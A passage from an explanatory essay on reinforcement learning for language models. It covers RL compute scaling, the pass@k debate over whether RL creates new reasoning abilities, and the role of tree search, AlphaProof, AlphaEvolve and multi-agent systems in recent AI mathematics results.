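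The easy puzzle accounts for most of the improvement in the average first answer, but it can't raise pass@16 because its pass@16 was already at the maximum. The gain on one hard puzzle offsets the loss on the other, so a flat pass@16 can hide both discoveries and losses. A developer who found a way to stop RL from strengthening wrong moves could keep the discoveries without the losses.

In their written search, the models also considered more and better alternative moves after RL, but they didn't look further ahead and still struggled to find continuations of more than five moves. With more of the same RL, their ability to propose and choose moves improved much faster than their ability to calculate deeply.

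Chess is very different from ordinary language, so the team repeated part of the experiment on mathematics. It pretrained a 1-billion-parameter language model mostly on mathematical text, saved 14 versions at points between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens, and gave each the same fine-tuning and RL. Again, versions with lower pretraining loss scored higher after RL, and those pretrained for longer improved faster. This makes it less likely that the link between pretraining and RL is specific to chess. But the experiment used only one model size, so it doesn't test the changing shares.

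### Dividing a fixed number of attempts

A developer also has to decide how to use the compute within RL. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, investigated this with about 120,000 GPU-hours and three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. They measured compute by the total number of attempts:

C = B_p · n · M

*B_p* is the number of problems in each update, *n* is the number of attempts at each problem, and *M* is the number of updates. With about a million attempts in total and 32 problems per update, a developer could make 8 attempts at each problem and update the model 4,096 times, or make 512 attempts at each and update it 64 times.

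The best number of attempts per problem rose with the compute budget and then levelled off. Using fewer attempts gave faster early progress but an earlier plateau. On easy problems, which the model solved 30% to 60% of the time before training, the best number rose to 512, and 2,048 did no better. It levelled off earlier on hard problems, which the model solved at most about 6% of the time before training. On these, using very many attempts per problem wasted attempts on problems that gave the model nothing to learn from.

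On the easy problem set, more attempts per problem mainly made the model more consistent, so it more often got all four test attempts right. On the hard set, they mainly widened the range of problems it could solve at least once. More attempts also reduced interference, in which learning one problem makes the model worse at another. With more attempts per problem, progress at a given amount of compute was more even across problems.

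These results make it hard to give a single estimate of the return on RL compute. Two developers with the same model, problems and total compute can get different scaling curves, and one may reach a plateau that the other gets past by making more attempts per problem. The results also suggest that the 10,000-fold figure may not apply generally, since it reflects the choices OpenAI made for two early reasoning models.

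### From small experiments to frontier models

Even a scaling law that predicts well can be wrong between its data points. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained agents from scratch on two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. The average score was hard to predict because a game can award many points for one new skill and few for another. The team got much better predictions by converting the scores to Elo ratings, running every agent on the same set of game levels and counting the higher scorer on each level as the winner.

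The team used small runs to predict the Elo rating of agents trained with up to 100 times more compute. At the largest scale, the predictions were about 80 points too high in both games, an error of about 11 percentage points in the expected win rate. That is accurate enough to be useful when extrapolating so far. The largest Craftax agent set a record of 54.0% of the maximum score, compared with 20.6% for the previous best, but it used 135 billion frames of play, compared with 4 billion for the earlier agent.

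In Craftax, however, a larger model did better than a smaller one at a low budget, worse at three times that budget, and better again at ten times. The researchers suspect that the agents were switching skills. They first learned to fight enemies for points, then learned to enter a dungeon and stopped fighting. Replacing one skill with another needed little extra capacity, so the smaller model benefited more from being able to play more of the game with the same compute. Zheng and colleagues doubt that any single law holds for every RL environment. A language model that trains on many kinds of task at once has many opportunities for one skill to interfere with another.

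The difference in size is another reason for caution. The chess model whose best RL share reached 32% had 20 million parameters, and a trillion-parameter model is 50,000 times larger. Small experiments are good for comparing methods and showing which quantities affect each other, but they are much weaker evidence that particular numbers, such as a best share of 32% or a ceiling of 0.61, will hold for a far larger model trained on different tasks.

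Some evidence comes from large models. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes the latest RL training at Xiaomi, a Chinese company. Xiaomi's larger model has 1.02 trillion parameters, with 42 billion active per token. RL that cost $2.6 million raised its score on DeepSWE, a test of long software tasks, from 58.4 to 72.6. A smaller model rose from 48.7 to 65.7 for $0.9 million. Both also improved at automating office work and at building websites from images and descriptions. RL was still clearly worth the money at these prices, but these gains don't show how much another tenfold increase in compute would bring.

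The Xiaomi models generally used more tokens per task as they improved, which fits Ord's account of where the gains come from. But this growth depends partly on the reward. In a separate experiment with the smaller model, Xiaomi had another model compare the successful attempts and give more credit to the better ones. The answers then grew slowly and the scores kept improving. Without this grading, the answers grew much faster, more of them hit the length limit, and the improvement was hard to sustain. So developers have some control over how much inference compute a model uses after further RL.

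Developers also have some control over the ceiling on performance, because they choose the tasks. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, more RL compute meant more passes through the same collection of problems. A model trained this way will eventually run out of things to learn, whatever the algorithm. In the *IsoCompute Playbook* experiments, models trained on only 500 problems reached their peak performance on new problems earlier than models trained on 6,000, then got worse with further training.

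Suppose a model has reached its ceiling of 0.61 on one set of tasks. On a second set, which it has never trained on, it scores 0.10 and its ceiling is 0.50. More RL on the first set would add almost nothing, but training on both could raise the average score from about 0.36 to 0.56, provided the model doesn't forget the first set while it learns the second. The laboratories' bet on large numbers of RL environments can therefore make sense even if performance levels off in each one. Continued gains from RL would then depend on a steady supply of new tasks of suitable difficulty.

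## Whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or brings out old ones

A supply of harder tasks helps only if RL can teach a model to do things it couldn't do before. Many researchers doubt that it can, and think RL mostly makes a model more likely to give good answers it already gave occasionally. If they are right, the base model limits what RL can achieve, and a developer who wants a model to solve new kinds of problem has to improve pretraining or find a stronger model for it to imitate. That would be a serious problem for Antonoglou's improvement loop, in which repeated rounds of search and training take a model far beyond what it learned from people.

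### Counting successes in many attempts

The usual test compares a model before and after RL using pass@k with a large *k*. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, it fails *k* times in a row with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model finds the right answer 2% of the time, the chance that it fails 256 times in a row is 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 0.6%. The chance that it finds the answer at least once is therefore about 99.4%.

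| Success in one attempt | At least one success in 16 | At least one success in 256 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100% | 100% |
| 2% | 28% | 99.4% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 23% |
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 2.5% |

If RL raises the success rate from 2% to 90%, pass@1 rises sharply but pass@256 barely changes. Most researchers would describe this as better use of an old ability. If RL raises the rate from 0.01% to 2%, pass@1 barely changes but pass@256 goes from 2.5% to 99.4%, which looks like a new ability. The two cases differ only in degree, because a language model gives every possible text some probability, so any base model would solve any problem with enough attempts.

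### The result that started the dispute

The dispute began in April 2025 with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025), which compared open models before and after RL on mathematics, coding and visual problems. Most of the mathematics models were versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and models were given up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. The RL-trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On a set of problems from Google's Minerva project, the largest base model solved about 9% more problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts.

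Yue and colleagues also found that, over the course of a training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Six RL algorithms gave similar results. The team concluded that current RL stays within the limits of the base model.

A model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, by contrast, beat its base model at every value of *k*. The team took this as a sign that imitation can teach new reasoning and RL can't. But R1's own reasoning came partly from RL, and R1 started from a much larger base model. The comparison shows that the small model could learn more, but not how R1 acquired the reasoning it was trained to imitate.

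A model can pass this test by lucky guessing. Answers to the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would get the correct answer at least once in 1,024 tries about 64% of the time. A model whose wrong answers vary widely gets more right answers by luck than one that repeats the same mistake. Since RL tends to make answers less varied, the test is probably somewhat biased in favor of base models.

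The bias is unlikely to explain the whole result. Yue's team read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions in GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The base model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 questions, and the RL-trained model did so for 23. The same pattern appeared in coding, where a program has to pass a set of tests and guessing is nearly useless.

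### More attempts, and a look inside the models

In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) allowed models up to 16,384 attempts on some puzzles. Four of the researchers had helped develop ProRL, a small NVIDIA model trained with unusually long RL, which earlier work had presented as evidence that RL can expand a model's reasoning. Of the 3,404 problems in the new test, one version of ProRL solved 48 that its starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model could solve. Because some problems are solved only rarely, chance alone would produce some gains and losses, but in about equal numbers. Losses also exceeded gains for every other model in the study, though only slightly for several of them.

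The starting model had already learned to imitate R1, so this tests what additional RL does to a model that has indirectly benefited from it. The skeptics' data also shows some expansion of abilities, because ProRL kept a lead on three kinds of puzzle at the largest number of attempts. One was a version of graph coloring, in which neighboring points must have different colors.

Other researchers have looked for new abilities inside the networks. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (September 2026), Du, Tang and colleagues took 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The base model solved each of the 29 at least once in 64 attempts. But it was already right on 23.5% of attempts at these problems, so they were easy enough that they could hardly reveal a new ability.

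In a more informative analysis, they used a sparse autoencoder to break a similar model's internal activity down into features that people can often interpret. The features that RL strengthened mostly concerned layout, such as arithmetic symbols, paragraph breaks and the start of a new step. Adding these features to the base model's activity, without changing its weights, reproduced about 80% of the gain from RL.

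Much of that gain came from learning to present answers in the form the checking program accepted. The program required the answer to be inside a particular marker, and accuracy under this rule rose from 5.0% to 17.5% during a short RL run. When the researchers counted correct answers with or without the marker, accuracy rose from 27.5% to 30.8%. In a longer run, accuracy without the marker rule rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so the model's arithmetic did improve, but more slowly than its formatting.

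Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, found a similar contrast between RL and SFT in several open models. They tried to predict each trained model's behavior by extrapolating linearly from the starting model along the change in its weights. The predictions were close for RL and very poor for SFT, which suggests that RL had mostly reused existing internal features. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that RL changed which answers a model produced without reorganizing its internal representation of arithmetic errors.

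These findings fit O'Neill's observation that RL changes a model's weights very little. But a small change could be enough to connect skills the model had never used together, so the findings don't settle how much it can do after RL.

### Agents that search for information

Yue and colleagues had suggested that RL might do more for agents, which can learn from the results of their actions. Zhai, Shao and colleagues tested this in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (April 2026), using a 7-billion-parameter model with a search tool. Some questions required two searches in sequence, such as finding out who directed a film and then looking up the director's nationality. An agent that searches only once per attempt can't reliably answer such questions, however many attempts it makes.

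The team gave the agent 64 attempts at each of 100 questions of this kind, with up to five searches per attempt. The base model solved 77 and the RL-trained model solved 81. The two models performed about equally with few attempts, and the gap widened with more, which is the reverse of Yue's result. The training had not included mathematics without the search tool, and there both models solved 84 out of 100 problems.

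A gain of four questions is small. The RL-trained agent solved five that the base model missed, but missed one that the base model solved. If a model solves a question 1% of the time, it has only a 47% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts, so two tests of the same model would give different results on that question about half the time. On mathematics, the RL-trained model gained three problems and lost three, which gives an idea of how much results vary by chance.

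The comparison with imitation is stronger. Another copy of the model, fine-tuned on expert examples for the same 200 training questions, solved only 73. The RL-trained agent solved nine questions that this copy missed and missed only one that the copy solved. Zhai and colleagues traced the benefit of RL mainly to how the agent used the information it found, since the base model already had the same search strategies. A model can apparently learn to answer new questions by combining old strategies more effectively.

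### Putting known skills together

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) report the clearest case of a new ability. They adapted Manufactoria, an old computer game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the colors on their tapes. They wrote new puzzles and invented a programming notation for the solutions, so no model could have seen either in pretraining. On one family of puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model solved none in 128 attempts at each (a pass@128 of zero).

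RL with a right-or-wrong reward failed, because no attempt ever succeeded. The researchers then trained in two stages:

1. They rewarded the model for the share of test cases its program passed, so a program that sorted some robots correctly earned partial credit. This soon stopped helping, and the model still produced almost no complete solutions.
2. They went back to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded. Then the success rate suddenly climbed to nearly 100%.

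The trained model solved the whole family of puzzles, including test puzzles it had not trained on. This result is hard to explain as better use of answers that the base model already gave. A researcher who stopped the second stage after 400 steps would have concluded that RL had failed, so short experiments can mislead. But people had designed the partial credit, and the ability covered only this narrow family.

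RL seems to extend a combination of skills much more easily than it discovers one, though other experiments conflict on whether it can combine skills without help. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models had to carry the result of one algebra problem into the next. After the models were fine-tuned on chains of two problems, RL extended the skill to chains of three to five. Without that fine-tuning, RL achieved nothing, although the model could solve the individual problems. *Select and Improve* notes that this conflicts with earlier work in which RL did teach a model to combine skills it already had. In *OMEGA* (2025), an earlier set of mathematics tests from Sun's group, RL improved separate skills a good deal, but the gains did not reliably carry over to problems that needed two of them.

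A few examples from a stronger source can therefore make a large difference. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) first gave a model 256 attempts at each training problem to find the limit of its ability. They chose 10 problems that it solved only after many attempts and 10 that were slightly too hard for it, fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to these, and then ran ordinary RL on problems of suitable difficulty. They repeated the process three times with each of five models. On average, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary RL alone lowered it by 0.5.

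The title credits RL with the improvement, but at least some of the new reasoning came from the teacher. A frontier developer might have no stronger model as a teacher and would then have to pay human experts for worked solutions. That is affordable if 20 solutions per round are enough, but nobody has shown this for a frontier model.

### What a higher success rate is worth

Even if RL only made models more reliable at problems they could already solve, it could still be very useful. Wu's team gave ProRL and its starting model a hard set of graph-coloring puzzles. Both models solved every puzzle when given 2,048 attempts at each, so by this test RL did not expand what the model could solve. On the first attempt, however, the starting model solved 12% of the puzzles and ProRL solved 96%.

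Raising a success rate from 1% to 90% cuts the average number of attempts needed from 100 to about 1.1. The improvement matters even more when nothing can check the answers automatically, because a user can't pick out the one good answer from 99 bad ones.

Reliability also compounds over long tasks. Suppose a job has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and the model can't tell when a step has gone wrong. If RL raised its success rate on each step from 1% to 90%, its success rate on the whole job would rise from one in 10²⁰ to 35%. Researchers testing single steps would conclude that RL had created no new ability, yet the model could now do a job that had been far out of reach. This is a strong reason to expect RL to matter for agents even if Yue's account of single problems is right.

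RL could also improve models a lot within the base model's limits. In Yue's comparison of RL algorithms, the trained models' pass@1 was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. An algorithm that closed this gap would produce a far better model without expanding the range of problems it can solve in principle.

### The loss of variety and Move 37

RL usually makes answers less varied. Suppose a model knows two correct ways to solve a problem and uses a familiar one 30% of the time and an unusual one 3% of the time. In a group of 16 attempts, the familiar method appears about five times, while the unusual one appears about once every two groups. GRPO gives both the same advantage when they succeed, so the familiar method gets about ten times as much reinforcement. The model then uses the familiar method more often, which earns it even more reinforcement in the next round.

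In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 passes through about 7,500 mathematics problems. Over the last three-quarters of the run, pass@1 on two harder test sets rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

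The researchers blame training on problems that the model can already solve. A model that succeeds once in eight attempts would almost certainly succeed within 256, so further training on that problem can't raise its pass@256 and can only make the answers more alike. When the team trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder tests. This was possible because their reward, unlike GRPO's, penalizes wrong answers even when the whole group is wrong, which shifts probability toward answers the model has not tried. A refined version of the method raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3% to 63.3%, but that is a difference of only three problems out of 30, and random guessing can account for some successes on this test. On the other three sets, it roughly matched the base model. The evidence that the method prevents losses is stronger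 than the evidence that it creates new abilities.

Making the model's output more random is only a partial remedy. When Yue and colleagues raised the randomness of an RL-trained model's output to match the base model's, pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Wu and colleagues found that some RL-trained models became less certain about their next token even though their final answers became more alike. Such a model may word its reasoning in many ways but still reach the same answer.

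The losses matter most for programs that generate and check many answers. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports that, for one family of models, RL helps when a model's most common answer is right and hurts when the right answer is present but less common. The chess study found both effects on hard puzzles. Programs that check many answers are most useful on such problems, so RL can leave them with fewer correct answers to find.

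Reinforcement learning alone may struggle to produce the hoped-for equivalents of AlphaGo's Move 37, which came from search. Basic GRPO has nothing like AlphaZero's bonus for neglected moves. If a model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing an original idea in each answer, the idea would appear in about one of every 600 groups of 16 sampled answers, and training on other answers could make it rarer still.

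GRPO strongly rewards a surprising correct answer when the model's other attempts at the problem fail. But when familiar methods already work, a right-or-wrong reward gives a brilliant solution no more credit than a dull one, whereas a brilliant move in Go gets credit for making a win more likely. RL on language models is therefore more likely to produce something original on problems that can be checked automatically and have no familiar solution, provided the model finds a correct answer at least once.

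Direct tests of originality have been discouraging so far. In *OMEGA*, accuracy stayed near zero in most cases that required a new strategy. Sun and colleagues later trained models to write programs that simulate a bouncing ball. The models did fairly well when two familiar complications appeared together, but badly when a special starting position required a different kind of solution. The models in these studies were mostly small and trained on narrow sets of tasks, so the results are weak evidence about what a frontier model could find.

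### When each result holds

Nguyen and colleagues offer the best explanation for the conflicting results. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on easy problems, hard problems or a full set of both, and measured pass@128 on three sets of test problems:

| Problems used for RL | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| Full set | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
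| Easy problems | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
| Hard problems | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |

Training on hard problems gave the best results of the three, though it improved on the starting model by about a point at most. When the team continued this training from 512 steps to 2,048, the model solved more and more of the problems that the starting model could not solve. It also lost the ability to solve easier ones, and its overall pass@128 fell. A test with many easy problems can therefore hide a new ability. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, also attributes much of the disagreement to how well the base model already suits the task.

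The base model is most likely to limit what RL can achieve in subjects it already knows well, such as school and competition mathematics, when training keeps returning to problems it can sometimes solve. RL can add abilities where the base model nearly always fails, but it needs help getting its first successes. That help came from partial credit in the factory puzzles and from a teacher's solutions in Cai's experiments. Training also has to last long enough for rare successes to become common, without making the model lose abilities it already had.

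The RL-trained models in all these experiments had at most 32 billion parameters, and many of the runs lasted 100 to 2,000 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. RL could add more to a larger base model, which has more skills to combine and more often reaches a first success that RL can reinforce. But a larger model also has fewer gaps in the subjects researchers usually test, so any new abilities would be harder to see there. Developers who build RL environments for work their models can't yet do, and give credit for partial progress, are working under conditions closer to those of the factory puzzles than to those of Yue's experiments.

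## Whether explicit search is still needed

RL could drive progress even if search does not, because each can help without the other. RL can improve a model that gives a single answer, and a program that tries many answers and keeps the best can improve results without changing the model's weights. Most of the doubt concerns explicit search, in which a separate program around the model decides what to try next. R1 did well without explicit search, so language models may need AlphaGo's reinforcement learning but not its tree search.

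### Why tree search suits Go better than language

A Go player has at most 361 possible moves, so there are about 6 trillion possible sequences of five moves. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can continue a text by five tokens in 10²⁵ ways. Most of those continuations are nonsense, and a good model gives them almost no probability, so the comparison exaggerates the difficulty of searching text. A more serious problem is that sensible continuations seldom repeat.

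AlphaZero's search depends on visiting promising moves hundreds of times, and each move's share of visits becomes the training target. Jang told the Dwarkesh Podcast that a language model would most likely never sample the same step twice. "Let n be even" and "Suppose n = 2k" begin the same argument, but a simple tree search treats them as different moves. After 800 simulations, it could have 800 differently worded steps with one visit each. The training target would then give every step the same probability, so the model would not learn which was best.

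A developer can make the search revisit the same steps by allowing only a few candidates at each point. But if none of those candidates contains the necessary idea, searching the same tree for longer won't find it.

Tree search also needs a good estimate of how an unfinished attempt is going. Suppose a solution takes ten steps, each a choice between a good continuation and a bad one. If the program's value estimates pick the good one 80% of the time, it makes all ten choices correctly in only 11% of attempts. At 95%, that rises to 60%. A search can go back after a mistake, but only if later estimates reveal it.

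*DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek ran into both problems early in R1's development. DeepSeek prompted the model to mark the separate steps of its reasoning so that a tree could branch between them. It then used MCTS, guided by a pretrained value model, to search for answers to training questions. It trained both models on the results and repeated the process, much as AlphaZero does. DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend each point to keep the tree manageable, but this could leave the search stuck with poor options. It also found a value model for individual steps very hard to train, so repeated rounds didn't keep improving the reasoning model.

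DeepSeek's failure with MCTS was limited to the loop meant to improve the model through repeated search. DeepSeek found that MCTS could still improve answers at inference when it had a pretrained value model. It also cautioned that its failure didn't prove the approach couldn't work, and today's models are much better than the ones it used.

Researchers have kept trying to use tree search with language models. *DeepSearch* (2025) builds a modified MCTS into RL training. It compares the unexplored ends of the whole tree and extends the most promising, instead of walking down from the root each time. Jang thought the value of tree search for language models was still unsettled, and he expected some form of looking ahead to return. He thought it was better suited to mathematics, where a program can back up and compare paths, than to a business negotiation.

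### Search inside the written reasoning

R1-Zero does much of this without a search tree. In one example from its training, it tried to solve √(a − √(a + x)) = x by squaring both sides twice, which gave a fourth-degree equation. Then it wrote "Wait" and went back to the original equation to check its approach. DeepSeek noticed that the model suddenly began using "wait" much more often at one point in training.

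Shen and colleagues taught chess models to write out an entire search tree as a single piece of text. Among the larger models, those fine-tuned on these trees were more likely to solve a puzzle at least once in 16 attempts than those fine-tuned on the answers alone.

The main advantage of written search is that later attempts can use the results of earlier ones. If one attempt shows that a method fails for negative numbers, that result is still in the model's context when it tries another method. Separately sampled answers lack this advantage because each is generated without access to the others.

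DeepSeek compared the two approaches on problems from mathematics competitions held in 2024. R1 solved 61.8% of them using an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length, solved 24.7% using 711 tokens. Voting among 16 of GPT-4o's answers barely helped, though it took more tokens than R1 used, about 11,400. This shows that many independent guesses can be a poor substitute for reasoning, but it doesn't isolate the effect of searching within one text, because GPT-4o is a different model without R1's training.

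R1 also learned to use more tokens on harder problems, from fewer than 7,000 on the easy ones to more than 18,000 on the hardest, whereas AlphaZero in training ran 800 simulations for every move.

### Parallel answers

A model that searches in its written reasoning can follow a wrong idea for thousands of tokens. Starting again from scratch helps. On the 2024 AIME, R1 was right 79.8% of the time with one answer and 86.7% when DeepSeek took its most common answer. At least one of 64 answers was right for 90.0% of the problems. Voting therefore captured about two-thirds of the gain possible from always picking a correct answer when there was one, and the remaining gain was one problem out of 30.

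Voting works for the AIME because the answers are whole numbers. Two correct proofs or programs may share almost no lines, so a system that produces several needs another way to choose between them. Deep Think, the Gemini mode used at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, explores several lines of thought in parallel. Hassabis called it "inspired by AlphaGo", but that phrase could describe a tree, a trained judge or a simple comparison of finished answers, so Deep Think is evidence for parallel search but not for MCTS.

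### AlphaProof

Formal mathematics removes most of the obstacles to tree search. In Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check, people usually build a proof from tactics, which are commands that each carry out a logical step. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe how AlphaProof searches for the right tactics:

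1. A network with 3 billion parameters reads the current state of the proof. It suggests several tactics and estimates how many steps remain.
2. Lean runs a tactic and either rejects it or returns the exact new state, just as the rules of Go determine the next position.
3. The program adds this state to its tree and uses the network's estimates to decide where to continue. Along the most important paths it samples extra tactics, so it isn't limited to its first few ideas.
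4. If a tactic splits the goal into several parts, the program has to prove all of them.
5. The search ends when Lean accepts a complete proof or the compute runs out.

The value estimate reflects the longest part of the remaining proof. If a goal splits into parts that need 3 and 7 more steps, its value is −7, not −10, which encourages the network to divide a problem into parts of similar difficulty. A bad estimate can waste time but can't produce a false proof, because Lean checks every step.

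AlphaProof's network first learned from about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics and 300,000 steps from human-written proofs. A Gemini model then turned about a million problems in ordinary language into 80 million formal ones. Even a mistranslated problem was useful, because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove it. RL on these problems took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's AI chip). As training progressed, AlphaProof needed much less search to reach the same score, as expected from Antonoglou's improvement loop.

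AlphaProof can also keep learning after it receives a hard problem. It generates many variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, runs the same RL on them, and returns to the original. The easier variants can provide the first rewards when the original provides none.

The results, by average compute per problem, were:

| Method | Compute per problem | Past Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
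|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Tree search | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| With RL on variants | 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| With RL on variants | 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The Olympiad set leaves out geometry, and the Putnam is a competition for undergraduates. Giving the tree search 360 times more compute added about 11 points on each set. RL on variants raised the scores further, but even the smaller of its two settings used 100 times as much compute as the largest tree search alone. The figures show that more learning can help after a long tree search, but not that it would beat a tree search given the same compute.

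For the 2024 Olympiad, experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. Some required an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini suggested hundreds of candidate answers and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. AlphaProof solved three of the five problems after two to three days of RL on each, including one that only five human contestants had solved. It solved neither of the combinatorics problems. Another system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, bringing the total to 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

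A year later, Deep Think, a mode of a general model, reached gold-medal standard. That weakens the case for specialist provers in competition mathematics, though the two systems faced different problems, so comparing their medals doesn't directly test the two methods. Hubert and colleagues pointed to a more important limit. Competition problems use a known library of concepts, whereas research often requires new ones, and searching through existing tactics doesn't obviously supply them.

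### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve searches through complete programs, so it does not have to judge how promising unfinished work is. This kind of evolutionary search starts with a working program and a test that scores it. A language model proposes changes, the test scores each new version, and the search keeps some of the better ones as starting points for the next round.

Suppose a scheduling program leaves 10% of a data center's machines idle. The model writes four new versions. One crashes, and the others leave 12%, 9% and 8% idle. The search might keep the 9% version as well as the 8% one, because it could contain an idea that leads to a better program later. The next round can build on small improvements like these, whereas Lean gives no partial credit for a proof with one gap.

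According to Hassabis, AlphaEvolve found a new way to multiply matrices, one of the basic operations in neural networks. He called this its "Move 37 moment". The comparison is fair in that a search found something people had missed. But the result doesn't show how far AlphaEvolve's Gemini model would have got by reasoning for as long without the evolutionary program.

This method can also work without RL on the language model, because its improvements accumulate in a collection of programs rather than in the model's weights. If progress came mainly from systems like this, the forecast about search would be right even if RL had stopped helping.

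### Teams of agents

Several copies of a model can also divide the work of a search. In Google's AI co-scientist, agents debate scientific hypotheses. Hassabis reported that the system analyzed decades of literature and reached a hypothesis about antimicrobial resistance that researchers at Imperial College London had spent years developing. That is impressive, but he didn't say how many wrong hypotheses it also proposed. Without an automatic check, debating agents can settle on a hypothesis that is persuasive but wrong.

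Lean provides that check in mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents wrote a computer-checked version of the theorem's proof in 11 days. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, so the agents were searching for a formal version of known mathematics rather than a new theorem. The work still required 13 million lines of Lean, about 29,500 intermediate theorems and roughly six billion output tokens. People occasionally told the agents what to prioritize but wrote no mathematics, according to Anthropic's technical report.

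The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The team then moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of theorem statements and their dependencies. An agent could use the graph to choose what to prove next, search for earlier results by their descriptions, and build on a theorem without reading its proof. The failed attempts contributed only about 7% of the final proof, not counting boilerplate.

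This is some of the best evidence that a program around the model can matter a good deal. However, Prove2Me worked more like a shared project plan than like MCTS. Its graph holds theorems that the final proof needs together, while a tree in Go holds alternative moves, of which the player needs only one.

### How AI systems produced the proofs of autumn 2026

On October 26, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 27-year-old conjecture that a standard logic problem takes exponential time to solve in the worst case. According to Anthropic's paper, as cited in Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), AI models wrote the Lean proof and further copies of them reviewed it. Anthropic therefore used several instances of its models and a proof checker to check the result, but the models could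 have found the argument in some other way.

In November, Anthropic and OpenAI both proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since 1979. Anthropic says an internal Claude model discovered the proof, wrote the 70-page paper and produced about 73,000 lines of Lean (Faisal, 2026, *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*). OpenAI's proof followed less than four hours later, with about 440,000 lines of Lean (新智元, 2026, *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了*). The proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps (张, 2026, *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*).

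A result credited to one model may have come from one copy reasoning for a very long time or from hundreds of copies trying different approaches. In its account of the Fermat project, Anthropic says that Claude has written many of its recent proofs and their Lean versions in parallel, and that it appears to use partial Lean proofs to test its ideas along the way. That would make the Lean checker part of the search. But Anthropic doesn't list the results this applies to, so it is only indirect evidence about the VP ≠ VNP result. The size of OpenAI's Lean proof doesn't show whether Lean helped its model find the argument.

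Google's December result is the clearest case of explicit organization. Two multi-agent systems, Cogentic and Aletheia2, worked with the mathematician Carlo Pagano to prove one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, which predicts the statistics of certain number systems. Both ran on an internal version of Gemini 4, and Cogentic also wrote the Lean proofs of the main theorems, according to 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* that a week earlier, Google had published six papers that Cogentic wrote with no human help after the first prompt. One paper improved on the best proven method for factoring whole numbers, which dated from 1992. But "multi-agent" is a broad label that could mean a tree search, an evolutionary search or something closer to a research group, and only the first two would owe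 much to AlphaGo or AlphaEvolve.

There is also evidence that strong models can do without such systems. OpenAI's Astra solved ten open problems, including proving that nonsofic groups (infinite groups that finite permutations cannot approximate) exist. OpenAI's earlier model Sol and Anthropic's Fable then proved the same result in their ordinary chat interfaces, according to a comment that Zvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Their users had the advantage of knowing that AI could solve the problem, and a chat product can run several lines of reasoning without showing them. Even so, this suggests that choosing the right question can matter more than building an elaborate program around the model.

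### When search is cheaper than training

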